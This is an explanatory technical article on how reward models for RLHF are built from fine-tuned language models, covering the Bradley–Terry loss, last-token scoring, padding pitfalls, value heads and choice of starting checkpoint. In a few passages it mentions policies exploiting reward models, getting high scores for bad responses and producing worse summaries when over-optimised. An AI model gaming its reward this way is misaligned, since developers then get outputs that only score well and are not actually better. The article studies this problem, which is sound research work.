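# Reward models built from a fine-tuned language model, and how they score responses outside their training data

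## What a reward model is for, and the terms needed to discuss it

A reward model is a neural network that scores a response, such as a chatbot's answer to a question, to estimate how well people would judge it. Developers use these scores to train language models. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Because the reward model is itself trained on human judgements, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

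A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but no simple program can check whether a summary is faithful or a piece of advice is tactful. People can, but they are slow and expensive. When Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to summarise in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, it produced about two million responses in a training run, while people made about 60,000 judgements. A reward model learns from the judgements people had time to make and estimates how they would judge the other responses.

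### The parts of a language model

Given any stretch of text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. To generate a response, a computer draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it.

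The network consists of a large backbone and a small final layer, called the output layer. The backbone turns the text into a vector, a long list of numbers called the hidden representation of the text. From this vector, the output layer computes one number for every token in the vocabulary and converts those numbers into probabilities. In the version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used, the hidden representation has 1,280 entries and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. A different layer attached to the same backbone could compute something else from the hidden representation, and the usual kind of reward model is built that way.

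### Three stages of training

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A Reddit post printed in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) helps illustrate the recipe. A 20-year-old man is nervous about his first ever date, which is the next day, with a girl he met at a festival. They will cycle to the beach, and the weather is sunny but not good enough for swimming. He asks what he should bring and what they should do. The post is the prompt, and the task is to summarise it in fewer than 48 tokens.

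The responses are two summaries from their models. Summary A says the writer has a beach date with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and do. Summary B says he is nervous and excited about his first ever date, which is tomorrow, and that they are cycling there, and asks for tips. The summaries are real, but the label and scores below are invented for illustration.

**Imitation.** Training starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text from the internet and doesn't reliably answer requests. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B was given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied the right name, then continued with calendar trivia and fragments of web pages. Given the post about the beach, such a model might write a summary, or it might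 just as well continue the post.

To change that, developers train it on demonstrations, which are example responses written by a person or a stronger model. For the beach post, the demonstration is the poster's own summary. Training raises the probability of each token in the demonstration, given the tokens before it. This is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, and it produces the SFT network. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, some from customers and some written by their team of about 40 contractors, who also supplied the demonstrations. The SFT network reliably writes summaries, but because it draws its tokens at random, it can write A on one attempt and something like B on the next.

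**Learning to score.** A labeller now reads the post with both summaries and picks the better one, say B, instead of writing a summary. The prompt, the two responses and the label make one comparison. Ouyang and colleagues collected many comparisons at once by having labellers rank four to nine responses to a prompt; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a second labeller would have reversed a fair share of the labels.

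The reward model begins as a copy of the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) network, with the output layer replaced by a scalar head, a small linear layer that turns the hidden representation into a single number, the score. Training on people's comparisons of responses then adjusts the network so that the difference between two scores predicts which response people prefer. If response A scores 0.4 and response B scores 1.4 after training, the prediction is that people prefer B.

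**Reinforcement learning.** The language model trained at this stage is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Here an action is a whole response. The policy starts as another copy of the SFT network. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). If the beach post comes up again, summaries resembling B score higher than those resembling A, so their probability rises. This stage needs no human labels, and Ouyang and colleagues needed only the text of 31,000 prompts.

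Left alone, this process could carry the policy anywhere the scores happen to be high. The recipe therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the SFT network. For a prompt x and a response y, the policy's training maximises

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ]

where r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives the response, π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the SFT network gives it, and β sets how much the penalty counts. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from its starting point.

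With β = 0.05, if the policy is ten times as likely as the SFT network to write summary B, the penalty is 0.05 × log 10, or about 0.12, which lowers B's score from 1.4 to about 1.3. If the policy is a trillion times as likely as the SFT network to write an odd response that scores 2.0, the penalty is about 1.4, which lowers that response's score to about 0.6, well below B's. A factor of a trillion is less extreme than it sounds, because over 48 tokens it takes less than a doubling of probability per token on average.

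Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of responding, and it keeps the responses close to those on which the reward model was trained. In some of the earlier experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty also had to keep passages coherent and on topic, because the labellers judged only style.

### Where the responses come from

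A response is on-policy if the current version of the policy produced it, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else, such as an earlier version, another model or a person. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores on-policy responses, but most of the comparisons it was trained on use older responses. For InstructGPT, most comparisons were between responses from SFT models, and only some used responses from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

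Ziegler and colleagues tested whether fresh comparisons improve a policy by collecting them during its training and retraining the reward model 19 times. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model had learned only from the original language model's samples. The fresh comparisons made no clear difference for continuing a story in a given style, which is a much easier task.

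Developers can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n, they sample n responses to the same prompt, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. With n = 16, the man with the beach date would get the top-scoring summary out of sixteen. This leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, and a larger n makes the result depend more on the reward model's scores. Developers can also train the language model on the highest-scoring responses, which is called rejection sampling. Lambert describes it as among the most widely used and least documented methods in this area.

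### How the recipe came about

Learning a reward from comparisons was used in games and robotics before it was applied to language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a program playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. The method was meant for tasks that people can recognise when done well but can't necessarily demonstrate, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text in 2019, with a reward model built on GPT-2 and a KL penalty. They got good results on style from 5,000 comparisons, but their summarisers mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which labellers liked, possibly because copied sentences are easy to check. Stiennon and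 colleagues worked more closely with their labellers, used models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and produced summaries of Reddit posts that people preferred to the ones Reddit users had written. InstructGPT then extended the method from summaries to the full range of customers' prompts. Labellers preferred the responses of its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. By the time ChatGPT came out, the three stages were the accepted way to finish training a language model.

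### Where scalar-head reward models stand now

The recipe has since become one part of a longer process. In the November 2026 edition of the book, Lambert divides the training that follows pretraining into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check replaces the reward model. The survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes the usual checks, which compare the final answer with the known one for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and run the code for programming tasks. These checks are reliable and take little compute, so there is little reason to use a learned reward model where they exist. They do not measure tone, tact or the quality of a summary. DeepSeek R1, the 2025 model that made verifiable rewards popular, still finished with a round of reinforcement learning that, according to Lambert,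 combined correctness checks with preference reward models.

Another alternative is the generative reward model, a language model that writes out a judgement instead of producing a number through a scalar head. NVIDIA uses one for its Nemotron models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) supports this choice by citing several studies in which generative reward models generalised better than scalar-head ones and so gave the policy fewer opportunities to get high scores for bad responses. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the generative model analyses the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring and ranking them. The system in *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules, generative reward models and outcome reward models, a term that usually means models trained to predict whether an answer is correct. Its developers found that the generative models were harder to exploit but gave more variable scores.

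Scalar-head reward models are still the most common kind, according to Lambert, who adds that generative ones tend to score lower on benchmarks. But in a newer comparison, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained one model of each kind from the same three-billion-parameter language model on the same preference data, and the generative one was clearly better at picking the preferred response from a pair. Most of that advantage disappeared when they used each model to train a policy. Their explanation, which is plausible, is that reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, which a scalar head supplies directly and a model built for comparing does not. This is a single comparison on a small model, and Wang and colleagues call it preliminary.

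Reward models also differ in how much compute they need. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* compares every pair of responses to a prompt, so eight responses require 28 written judgements. A scalar head scores the same eight in eight passes through the network, without generating text.

### The question

All of these uses require the reward model to score responses that nobody compared. Most of its training comparisons are between responses from the SFT network or policies close to it, while reinforcement learning aims to produce better ones. The question is whether a scorer trained on ordinary responses can be trusted to judge better ones. For example, none of the three summaries of the beach post that Stiennon and colleagues print, including the poster's own, mentions that it will be no day for swimming, although he is asking what to bring. If the policy produces a summary that includes this along with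 the first date, the cycling and the nerves, the reward model has to score it above A and B, even though its training may have included no summary that good. Stiennon and colleagues hoped that their reward model would generalise to new summaries, but they did not know how hard a policy could train against it before its scores became useless. When they trained far enough, the summaries got worse, a failure known as over-optimisation.

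## How a text generator is turned into a scorer

Replacing a language model's output layer with a scalar head takes a few lines of code. Where in the text the score is read and what the training loss leaves undetermined matter more, because both affect every later use of the scores.

### Replacing the output layer

The output layer of a language model is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has D entries, the same number as the hidden representation. For each token, the model computes the inner product of that token's row and the hidden representation by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products.

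In a reward model, a single vector u of length D, the scalar head, takes the place of this matrix. To score a response y to a prompt x, a computer runs the prompt and response together through the backbone, takes the hidden representation h(x, y) at the last token, and computes

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y) + b

The dot stands for the inner product, and b is the bias, a single adjustable number that some versions omit. The scalar head does the same calculation as one row of the old matrix, except that the result is not converted into a probability.

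In Llama 3.1 8B, a common starting point, D is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. The new head replaces the output matrix's roughly 525 million weights with about 4,100. The backbone's roughly 7.5 billion parameters carry over, and training on comparisons adjusts them together with the head. The design has hardly changed since InstructGPT. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still presents it as standard, with starting models that range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

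The new head starts out as random numbers. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the summarisation experiment of Stiennon and colleagues with open models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and documented details that earlier papers had left in the code. They draw each entry of u from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(D + 1), which is about 0.016 when D is 4,096. The standard deviation is small because the inner product adds up so many terms. With a standard deviation of 1, the sum of 4,096 random products would typically be about 64 times as large as an entry of the hidden representation, and training would begin with large, arbitrary score differences.

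### Why the score comes from the last token

The backbone produces a hidden representation at every token. In a language model of this kind, each representation depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so a representation from halfway through a summary of the beach post cannot reflect whether the summary later mentions the first date. Only the last token's representation depends on the whole response.

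Developers therefore add an end-of-text token, which marks where a response stops, and take the score there. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes this arrangement for a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The loss uses only the score at that position, so training gives no meaning to the head's outputs at other positions. For one summary, Huang and colleagues report outputs between about −7 and −2 for most of the text, rising to 0.24 at the closing question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-text token. The earlier outputs were almost always negative for every policy and reward model the team examined, so they do not measure how good the summary is up to that point.

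Finding the last token is easy to get wrong. Graphics processors handle texts in batches of equal length, so software fills out the shorter texts with padding tokens. The example code in Lambert's book counts the real tokens and uses that count as the last token's position, which works when the padding comes after the text. But generating text requires the padding in front. If a 60-token text has 40 padding tokens in front, position 60 holds the text's 20th token, and the code returns a meaningless score without an error message. Huang and colleagues pad on different sides in different stages and correct for it. In their largest reward model, the remaining difference averaged about 0.0005 per score.

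Many developers use the end-of-text token as padding, which causes two further problems. The code of Huang and colleagues finds the first padding token and steps back by one, so if the two tokens were the same, it would land on the last word of the response instead of on the end-of-text token. The SFT training code skips padding, so it would also skip the end-of-text tokens, and the network would never learn to stop. Huang and colleagues therefore use a separate padding token.

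A response can also lack an end-of-text token because the policy reached the length limit. The reward model never learned to score truncated text, so its score is unreliable. Huang and colleagues replace that score with a fixed −1, as they suspect the original experiment did. This also encourages the policy to finish within the limit.

### From comparisons to a loss

Labellers say which response is better, but they do not say by how much or assign a score. The link between their choices and the scores is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item i a positive strength p_i and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at

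P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

If one response has strength 3 and another has strength 1, people should prefer the stronger one three times out of four. A scalar head can produce negative numbers, so the strength of a response is set at e^r, where r is its score. Write r_w for the score of the preferred response and r_l for the score of the other. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_w) gives

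P(preferred over other) = e^(r_w) / (e^(r_w) + e^(r_l)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_w − r_l))) = σ(r_w − r_l)

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. The difference between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one response to the other.

Training looks for the parameters that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For a whole dataset this means maximising a product of many probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into something to minimise. The result for one comparison is the Bradley–Terry loss:

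L = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Suppose the preferred response scores 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is σ(1.5) = 0.82 and the loss is −log 0.82 = 0.20. If the labeller had chosen the other response, the probability would have been 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, whichever response the labeller chose.

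Because each response gets a single score, the model's predictions for A over B and for B over C determine its prediction for A over C. If A scores one point above B, and B one point above C, the model predicts that 73% of people prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and 88% prefer A to C. Human preferences do not always fit this pattern. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the limitations of the method, along with its inability to represent ties. Ouyang and colleagues dropped the ties from their data. However, using single scores puts all the responses to a prompt on one scale, even though labellers compare only a few of them directly.

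### What one comparison changes

The gradient of the loss shows how much a comparison changes the network. With d for the score difference r_w − r_l, its derivatives are

∂L/∂r_w = −(1 − σ(d)) and ∂L/∂r_l = 1 − σ(d)

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's, both with weight 1 − σ(d). In the example above the weight is 0.18. If the labeller had chosen the other response, it would have been 0.82, about four and a half times as large. The weight is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 only when the model confidently ranks the pair the wrong way round. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes this as a form of hard-example mining, but is slightly off in saying that pairs with similar scores get the largest gradients. A large weight helps when the model is wrong, but a mistaken label on an easy pair also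 gets a large weight.

For the head itself, the gradient is

∂L/∂u = −(1 − σ(d)) · (h_w − h_l)

where h_w and h_l are the hidden representations of the two responses. Each comparison adds to u a small multiple of the difference between them. Over many comparisons, u comes to point in the directions in which preferred responses tend to differ from rejected ones.

Under this formula, the size of the update depends on the distance between the two responses' hidden representations as well as on the size of the error, as Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Distance Distracts*. A response that refuses a harmful request and one that complies have representations that are far apart, while two programs that differ by a single logical error have representations that nearly coincide. If the model misranks both pairs equally badly, the pair of programs produces a much weaker update, although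 the model needs the correction just as much.

To check this, Xie and colleagues grouped pairs by score difference, which holds the error nearly constant, and found that gradients still grew with the distance between the two responses' representations. Across the categories of RewardBench, a widely used set of test comparisons, the reasoning pairs were the closest together and had the smallest gradients. Their method divides each comparison's loss by the distance between its two representations, relative to a running average. It improved reasoning results by more than 5% when starting models of two and three billion parameters were trained on 80,000 comparisons. However, the method relies on good labels. Two responses may also have similar representations because they are equally good, and the method then gives extra weight to a label that is nearly random.

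### Choosing a zero

Suppose one reward model gives the two beach summaries 0.4 and 1.4, and another gives them 100.4 and 101.4. The differences are the same, so the predicted preferences and the losses are the same, and training has no reason to favour either model. More generally, for any number c(x) that depends only on the prompt,

[r(x, y_w) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_l) + c(x)] = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

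The constant can differ from one prompt to the next, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. If a summary of one post scores 3 and a summary of another post scores 1, the loss doesn't guarantee that the first is the better summary. The bias b cancels in the same way, so its gradient is zero and training leaves it at its initial value.

Huang and colleagues found that training only loosely determines the level of the scores. They trained each size of reward model four times with different random seeds. At 2.8 billion parameters, pairwise accuracy was almost the same each time, at about 67% with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. But the average score had a standard deviation of about 2.4 across the four runs, more than the typical spread of scores within one model.

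Best-of-n does not need a fixed zero point, because it compares responses to the same prompt. The reinforcement learning objective does not need one either, because adding c(x) changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount. Practitioners usually set one anyway to make scores easier to read and to combine them with fixed numbers. Ouyang and colleagues chose the bias so that the labellers' demonstrations had an average score of 0, and Huang and colleagues did the same with summaries written by Reddit users. A positive score then means roughly that the reward model rates a response above the average demonstration. This is only approximate because the constant can differ for every prompt, and a single bias cannot correct for that. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes another common adjustment, which is to subtract a running average of the scores.

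The zero point of the reward scale can matter because unfinished responses get a fixed score of −1. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a finished summary from an SFT network scores −3.4, so an unfinished one would have scored higher. The −1 works as a penalty only once the policy's finished responses usually score above it.

Although the zero point of the scores is arbitrary, their scale affects the predicted percentages. Doubling every score would raise the 82% in the earlier example to 95%. In the same printed example, a summary from a trained policy scores 2.9 and the poster's own summary scores −1.7, so the formula predicts that 99% of people would prefer the policy's summary, which is a very confident prediction about a matter of taste. Huang and colleagues found that larger score differences went with higher accuracy, but not as closely as the formula requires.

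### How InstructGPT's reward model was trained

Ouyang and colleagues used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, up to 175 billion. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but their training was less stable and they would have greatly increased the compute needed for reinforcement learning. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward model produced equally strong policies.

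The team first shuffled all the pairs from the labellers' rankings into one dataset. The reward model overfitted within one epoch (a single pass through the data): it began to memorise its training comparisons and did worse on new ones. With nine ranked responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so even one epoch could use the same text for eight separate updates.

The solution was to process all the pairs from a prompt together and average their losses:

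L = −(1 / C(K, 2)) · Σ log σ(r_w − r_l)

K is the number of responses, and the sum runs over the C(K, 2) pairs of responses. The overfitting stopped, and accuracy on held-out comparisons improved considerably. This also saved compute, since nine passes through the network, one per response, supply the scores for all 36 comparisons. As Lambert notes, the averaging also stops prompts with more responses from dominating the loss. Each batch held 64 prompts and therefore up to 2,304 comparisons.

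Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model for only one epoch, because further epochs quickly led to overfitting. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by up to half made little difference. The final reward model started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public question-answering and language-understanding datasets, rather than from the SFT network. The researchers describe the reasons for this as mostly historical, and starting from the SFT network gave similar results.

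### What current recipes do differently

Huang and colleagues stayed close to the early recipe, training for one epoch on about 93,000 comparisons in batches of 64. More recent reward models usually start from a released chat model that was already trained further after SFT. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is twelve times the size of InstructGPT's reward model.

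The amount of data has grown even more. The main models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) learned from 26 million comparisons. Human annotators checked a small part of the data, and language models labelled much of the rest, using the human-labelled examples as a guide. In an early version, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons gave no improvement over a model trained on the small starting set. The developers also raised the batch size from 256 comparisons to 10,240 and kept the learning rate constant, which cut training compute by about 35% without changing the results.

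One epoch is still the usual choice, but the evidence for it is mixed. NVIDIA tried longer schedules for *Nemotron-Cascade* and got the best results from one epoch. *RLBFF* (2025) also used one epoch because of the known risk of overfitting. But *RewardBench 2* (2025) trained many reward models under controlled conditions, and eight of the best eighteen had trained for two epochs. The extra epoch did not make them inherently worse for training policies. The limit seen with InstructGPT probably depends on the data and the starting model.

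Some developers also change the loss to use information about how strongly a labeller preferred one response. Suppose the labeller rated the responses 5 and 2, a margin m of 3. Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted the margin inside the sigmoid:

L = −log σ(r_w − r_l − m)

For scores of 2.0 and 0.5, subtracting a margin of 3 from the difference raises the loss from 0.20 to 1.70, because a gap of 3 now corresponds to even odds. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns. The scaled Bradley–Terry loss instead multiplies the ordinary loss by the margin, giving 0.60 in this example. This gives the comparison more weight without requiring a particular gap between the scores. *HelpSteer3-Preference* uses the scaled loss because earlier work had found it better than both the ordinary loss and the version that subtracts the margin.

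### Value heads

Two other kinds of head have almost the same code as a reward model's scalar head but different training targets.

| Head | Position in the text | What it learns to predict | Usual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model output layer | Every token | The next token | Minus the log probability of that token |
| Scalar reward head | Last token | Which of two responses people prefer | Bradley–Terry |
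| Value head | Every token | The final score, from a partial response | Squared error |
| Multi-attribute head | Last token | A rating for each of several qualities | Squared error |

PPO needs a value head because the reward model scores only finished responses, while PPO adjusts the probability of each token. If the expected final score of a summary is 0.3 before it mentions the first date and 0.9 afterwards, the policy should become more likely to mention that date. A value model estimates these expected scores. In *T1* (2026), a system for training agents that work in a computer terminal, the value model is a second full-size copy of the policy's architecture with a scalar head in place of the output layer.

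The reward model stays fixed during reinforcement learning so that the policy has a stable target. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the value model has to keep training because the expected score of a half-written response depends on how the current policy would finish it. Ouyang and colleagues started their value model as a copy of the reward model, so problems in an unstable reward model would have carried over to the value model.

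*Start Classifying* (2026) also shows that with a squared-error loss on a single output, the gradient from one example can move the hidden representation only along the head's weight vector. The paper proposes predicting a probability for each of several ranges of the final score, which allows movement in more directions. The extra outputs alone are not enough, since a version that put all the target probability on a single range did worse. A reward model's scalar head has the same restriction as the single output, because a comparison pushes the two responses' hidden representations in opposite directions along the head's weight vector u.

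In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained one network to score both complete and partial responses. The method keeps the Bradley–Terry loss at the last token and adds two penalties at every earlier token. The first is the squared difference between that token's score and the final score, and the second is the squared difference between that token's score and the next token's. Both treat the later score as a fixed target, so that the final score does not drift towards the earlier ones. The score that minimizes these penalties at a given token is the average final score of responses that begin with the same text up to that token.

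To test the new reward models, Nikulkov scored only the first half of each response and checked how often the preferred one scored higher. Ordinary reward models were right 48% to 60% of the time, not much better than guessing. The new ones were right 58% to 89% of the time, and the largest models did best. Accuracy on complete responses barely changed. In one example, a list of Fibonacci numbers has a 10 where the 8 should be, and the score drops sharply at the mistake, then partly recovers as correct numbers follow.

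In PPO, a single frozen network of this kind served as both reward model and value model. This cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with comparable scores on held-out prompts. When a language-model judge directly compared the resulting policies, a version with a small trainable add-on for the value estimates did about as well as the standard method. The frozen version has a weakness in principle, because it estimates how responses like those in its training data would turn out, and the policy moves away from such responses during training. Nikulkov saw no loss of quality from this, but found that the estimates only approximate the true averages.

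### Heads for several attributes

A single score mixes together everything that labellers care about, such as correctness, coherence and length. A multi-attribute head replaces the vector u with a matrix that has one row per attribute, and it learns from ratings instead of comparisons. If W is this matrix and s is the list of ratings that a response received, the loss is

L = ‖W h(x, y) − s‖²

The training loss is the sum of the squared errors over the attributes. Because the ratings are numbers on a fixed scale, the scores have a definite zero, and two equally good responses can simply have the same rating.

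*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that reward models trained on ratings clearly outperformed Bradley–Terry models built from the same range of starting models, although the gap was much smaller for stronger starting models. Earlier work at around 70 billion parameters had found the two methods about equal. Some of the advantage may come from the data, since the comparison dataset left out pairs that annotators could not tell apart. Careful ratings are harder to collect in large numbers than comparisons.

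Developers can attach both heads to one backbone, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. They added the two losses together and trained on both comparisons and ratings. They used the resulting reward model to train a policy and to pick the best of up to 405 responses, on prompts unlike those in its training data. The combined model held up better than the ordinary reward model and several alternatives, even when they used only its Bradley–Terry head, so the ratings must have helped by changing the shared backbone. They measured quality with another, larger reward model, so the result shows better agreement with that model and only indirectly with people.

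## What the reward model keeps from the network it starts from

Before training on comparisons, a reward model's scalar head is random and the rest of its network comes from a language model, usually the SFT model. There are three reasons to start from the SFT model. Its backbone already represents what responses mean, so the reward model only has to learn which ones people prefer. It has already been trained on the format of a request followed by an answer. The policy also starts from the same network, so the reward model begins with a detailed representation of the kind of text the policy will write.

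### What the backbone already represents

One way to test the inherited representations is to freeze the backbone, so that training changes only the head. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, did this with Gemma 2B, a small chat model from Google, using 400,000 training comparisons from a large collection called Unified-Feedback. The frozen version reached a pairwise accuracy of 63.8% on held-out comparisons from the same collection, compared with 72.1% when training also adjusted the backbone. Guessing would give 50%, so the inherited representations contain some information about quality, but not enough to match the accuracy reached by training the backbone too.

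The frozen version reached 62.2% with 8,000 comparisons, and fifty times as many added less than two points, even though its head was a small nonlinear network rather than a single vector. A likely reason is that a language model's representation at the last token serves to predict the next token, which doesn't require a summary of how good the response was. The backbone may have detected an error halfway through a response without carrying that information to the last token, where the head uses it.

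The abilities of the starting network still matter a great deal. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* compares reward models built from 40 chat models of up to about 10 billion parameters. Replacing the popular Llama 3 models with the best alternative of similar size improved results by 3% to 14%. The chat models' scores on many ordinary language tests correlated strongly with the accuracy of the reward models built from them. The best single predictor was ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another.

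Specific skills also carry over. *RewardBench 2* includes mathematics questions, each with one correct and three incorrect responses. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong at mathematics, gave the correct response the highest score 71.6% of the time. A reward model trained on the same comparisons but built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is ten times as large, did so 69.9% of the time.

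### Which checkpoint to start from

Post-training now has several stages, so developers can start a reward model from any of several versions of the same network. Researchers can compare these versions using Tulu 3 8B, an openly documented model built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. Its developers released the network after SFT, after direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model), and after a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

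Two studies trained reward models from these checkpoints. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* used one small dataset and tested the reward models on the original RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* used about 350,000 comparisons and tested its reward models on its own benchmark, which is harder than the original.

| Starting network | RewardBench, small dataset | Newer benchmark, large dataset |
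|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B after the final stage | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |

In both experiments, reward models that started from the pretrained network performed worst. SFT raised the RewardBench score by more than 11 points, but unevenly. Accuracy on easy chat comparisons barely moved, from 93.9% to 95.3%, while accuracy on difficult chat comparisons rose from 53.7% to 70.8% and on safety from 64.7% to 84.9%. SFT probably helped more by teaching the distinctions that harder comparisons test, such as which requests to refuse, than by making the format familiar. An unfamiliar format should have lowered accuracy on the easy comparisons too.

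The drop after SFT is harder to interpret. Accuracy fell in all four categories, most sharply in reasoning, where it went from 85.8% to 78.5%, slightly below the pretrained network's 79.1%. This is odd because the final stage of Tulu's training was meant to improve mathematics. The researchers note that 69% of RewardBench's reasoning comparisons are about code, and suggest that the later stages may have weakened some abilities while improving alignment. They do not claim to have explained the drop, and they had few public checkpoints and a small dataset.

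The drop did not recur in the larger experiment. The SFT checkpoint was ahead of the later ones by at most 1.5 points with either dataset alone, and half a point behind with both together. The team had also done most of its tuning on the SFT checkpoint, which may have given it a slight advantage. The pretrained network's disadvantage was also smaller, at about three points. Perhaps a network can learn some of what it would have learned from SFT from a large set of comparisons instead, but the two experiments are too different to compare directly.

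Good evidence therefore supports starting a reward model from a network that has been through SFT, but little evidence suggests that SFT should be the last step before reward training. This fits the InstructGPT results, where the reward model worked about equally well whether it started from the SFT network or from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on other tasks.

### How a random head can damage the backbone

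The frozen-backbone test shows that the backbone has to change, but some changes do harm. The risk is greatest at the start of training, when the head's weight vector u is random. Each comparison pushes the two responses' hidden representations in opposite directions along u, and the early pushes are strong because the scores are still nearly equal.

The direction of the push, however, is almost arbitrary. If one direction in a 4,096-dimensional representation corresponded to quality, a random u would typically have a cosine of only about 1/√4096, or 1/64, with it. Training still starts to shift the backbone's representations along u, using whatever separates preferred from rejected responses in the training data.

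The head meanwhile adapts to these rearranged representations. For inputs unlike the training data, the backbone's features may have changed less or in other ways, so the head fits them badly. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) demonstrated this problem, known as feature distortion, in image classifiers. Across ten datasets, training the whole network gave 2% higher accuracy than training only the head on images like the training data, but 7% lower accuracy on images unlike it. The paper proposes training the head first, with the backbone frozen, and then training everything, so that the head is already useful when the backbone starts to change. This method was 10% more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on the unfamiliar images.

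Yang and colleagues looked for feature distortion in reward models. With only 8,000 training comparisons, the fully trained version did better on familiar data, but the frozen version was more accurate on HHH-Alignment, an unfamiliar set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (68.8% versus 65.1%). The two were nearly equal on MT-Bench, another unfamiliar test. With 40,000 comparisons, the fully trained version did better on both tests. Feature distortion thus seems to matter mainly when comparisons are scarce, and there is little direct evidence for it in reward models.

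### Keeping the output layer

Instead of training the head first, Yang and colleagues kept the old output layer. In their reward model, the output layer and the reward head both work from the same hidden representation, and training minimises

L = (1 − α) · L_BT + α · L_text

L_BT is the Bradley–Terry loss. L_text falls when the output layer gives a higher probability to the preferred response. If the backbone lost the information needed to predict words, L_text would rise, so training to reduce L_text helps keep that information. With α = 0.01, L_BT still has most of the weight.

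Yang and colleagues motivate the extra loss by imagining a reward model trained against a policy that seeks high scores under a KL penalty, so the reward model has to avoid giving the policy easy gains. The best policy for any given reward model has a known formula. Substituting that formula, and assuming that preferred responses have an average score of zero, produces a loss that raises the probability of preferred responses. In the derivation, the policy defined by the reward model assigns this probability. The actual method uses a separate output layer that shares only the backbone with the reward model, so the derivation motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works.

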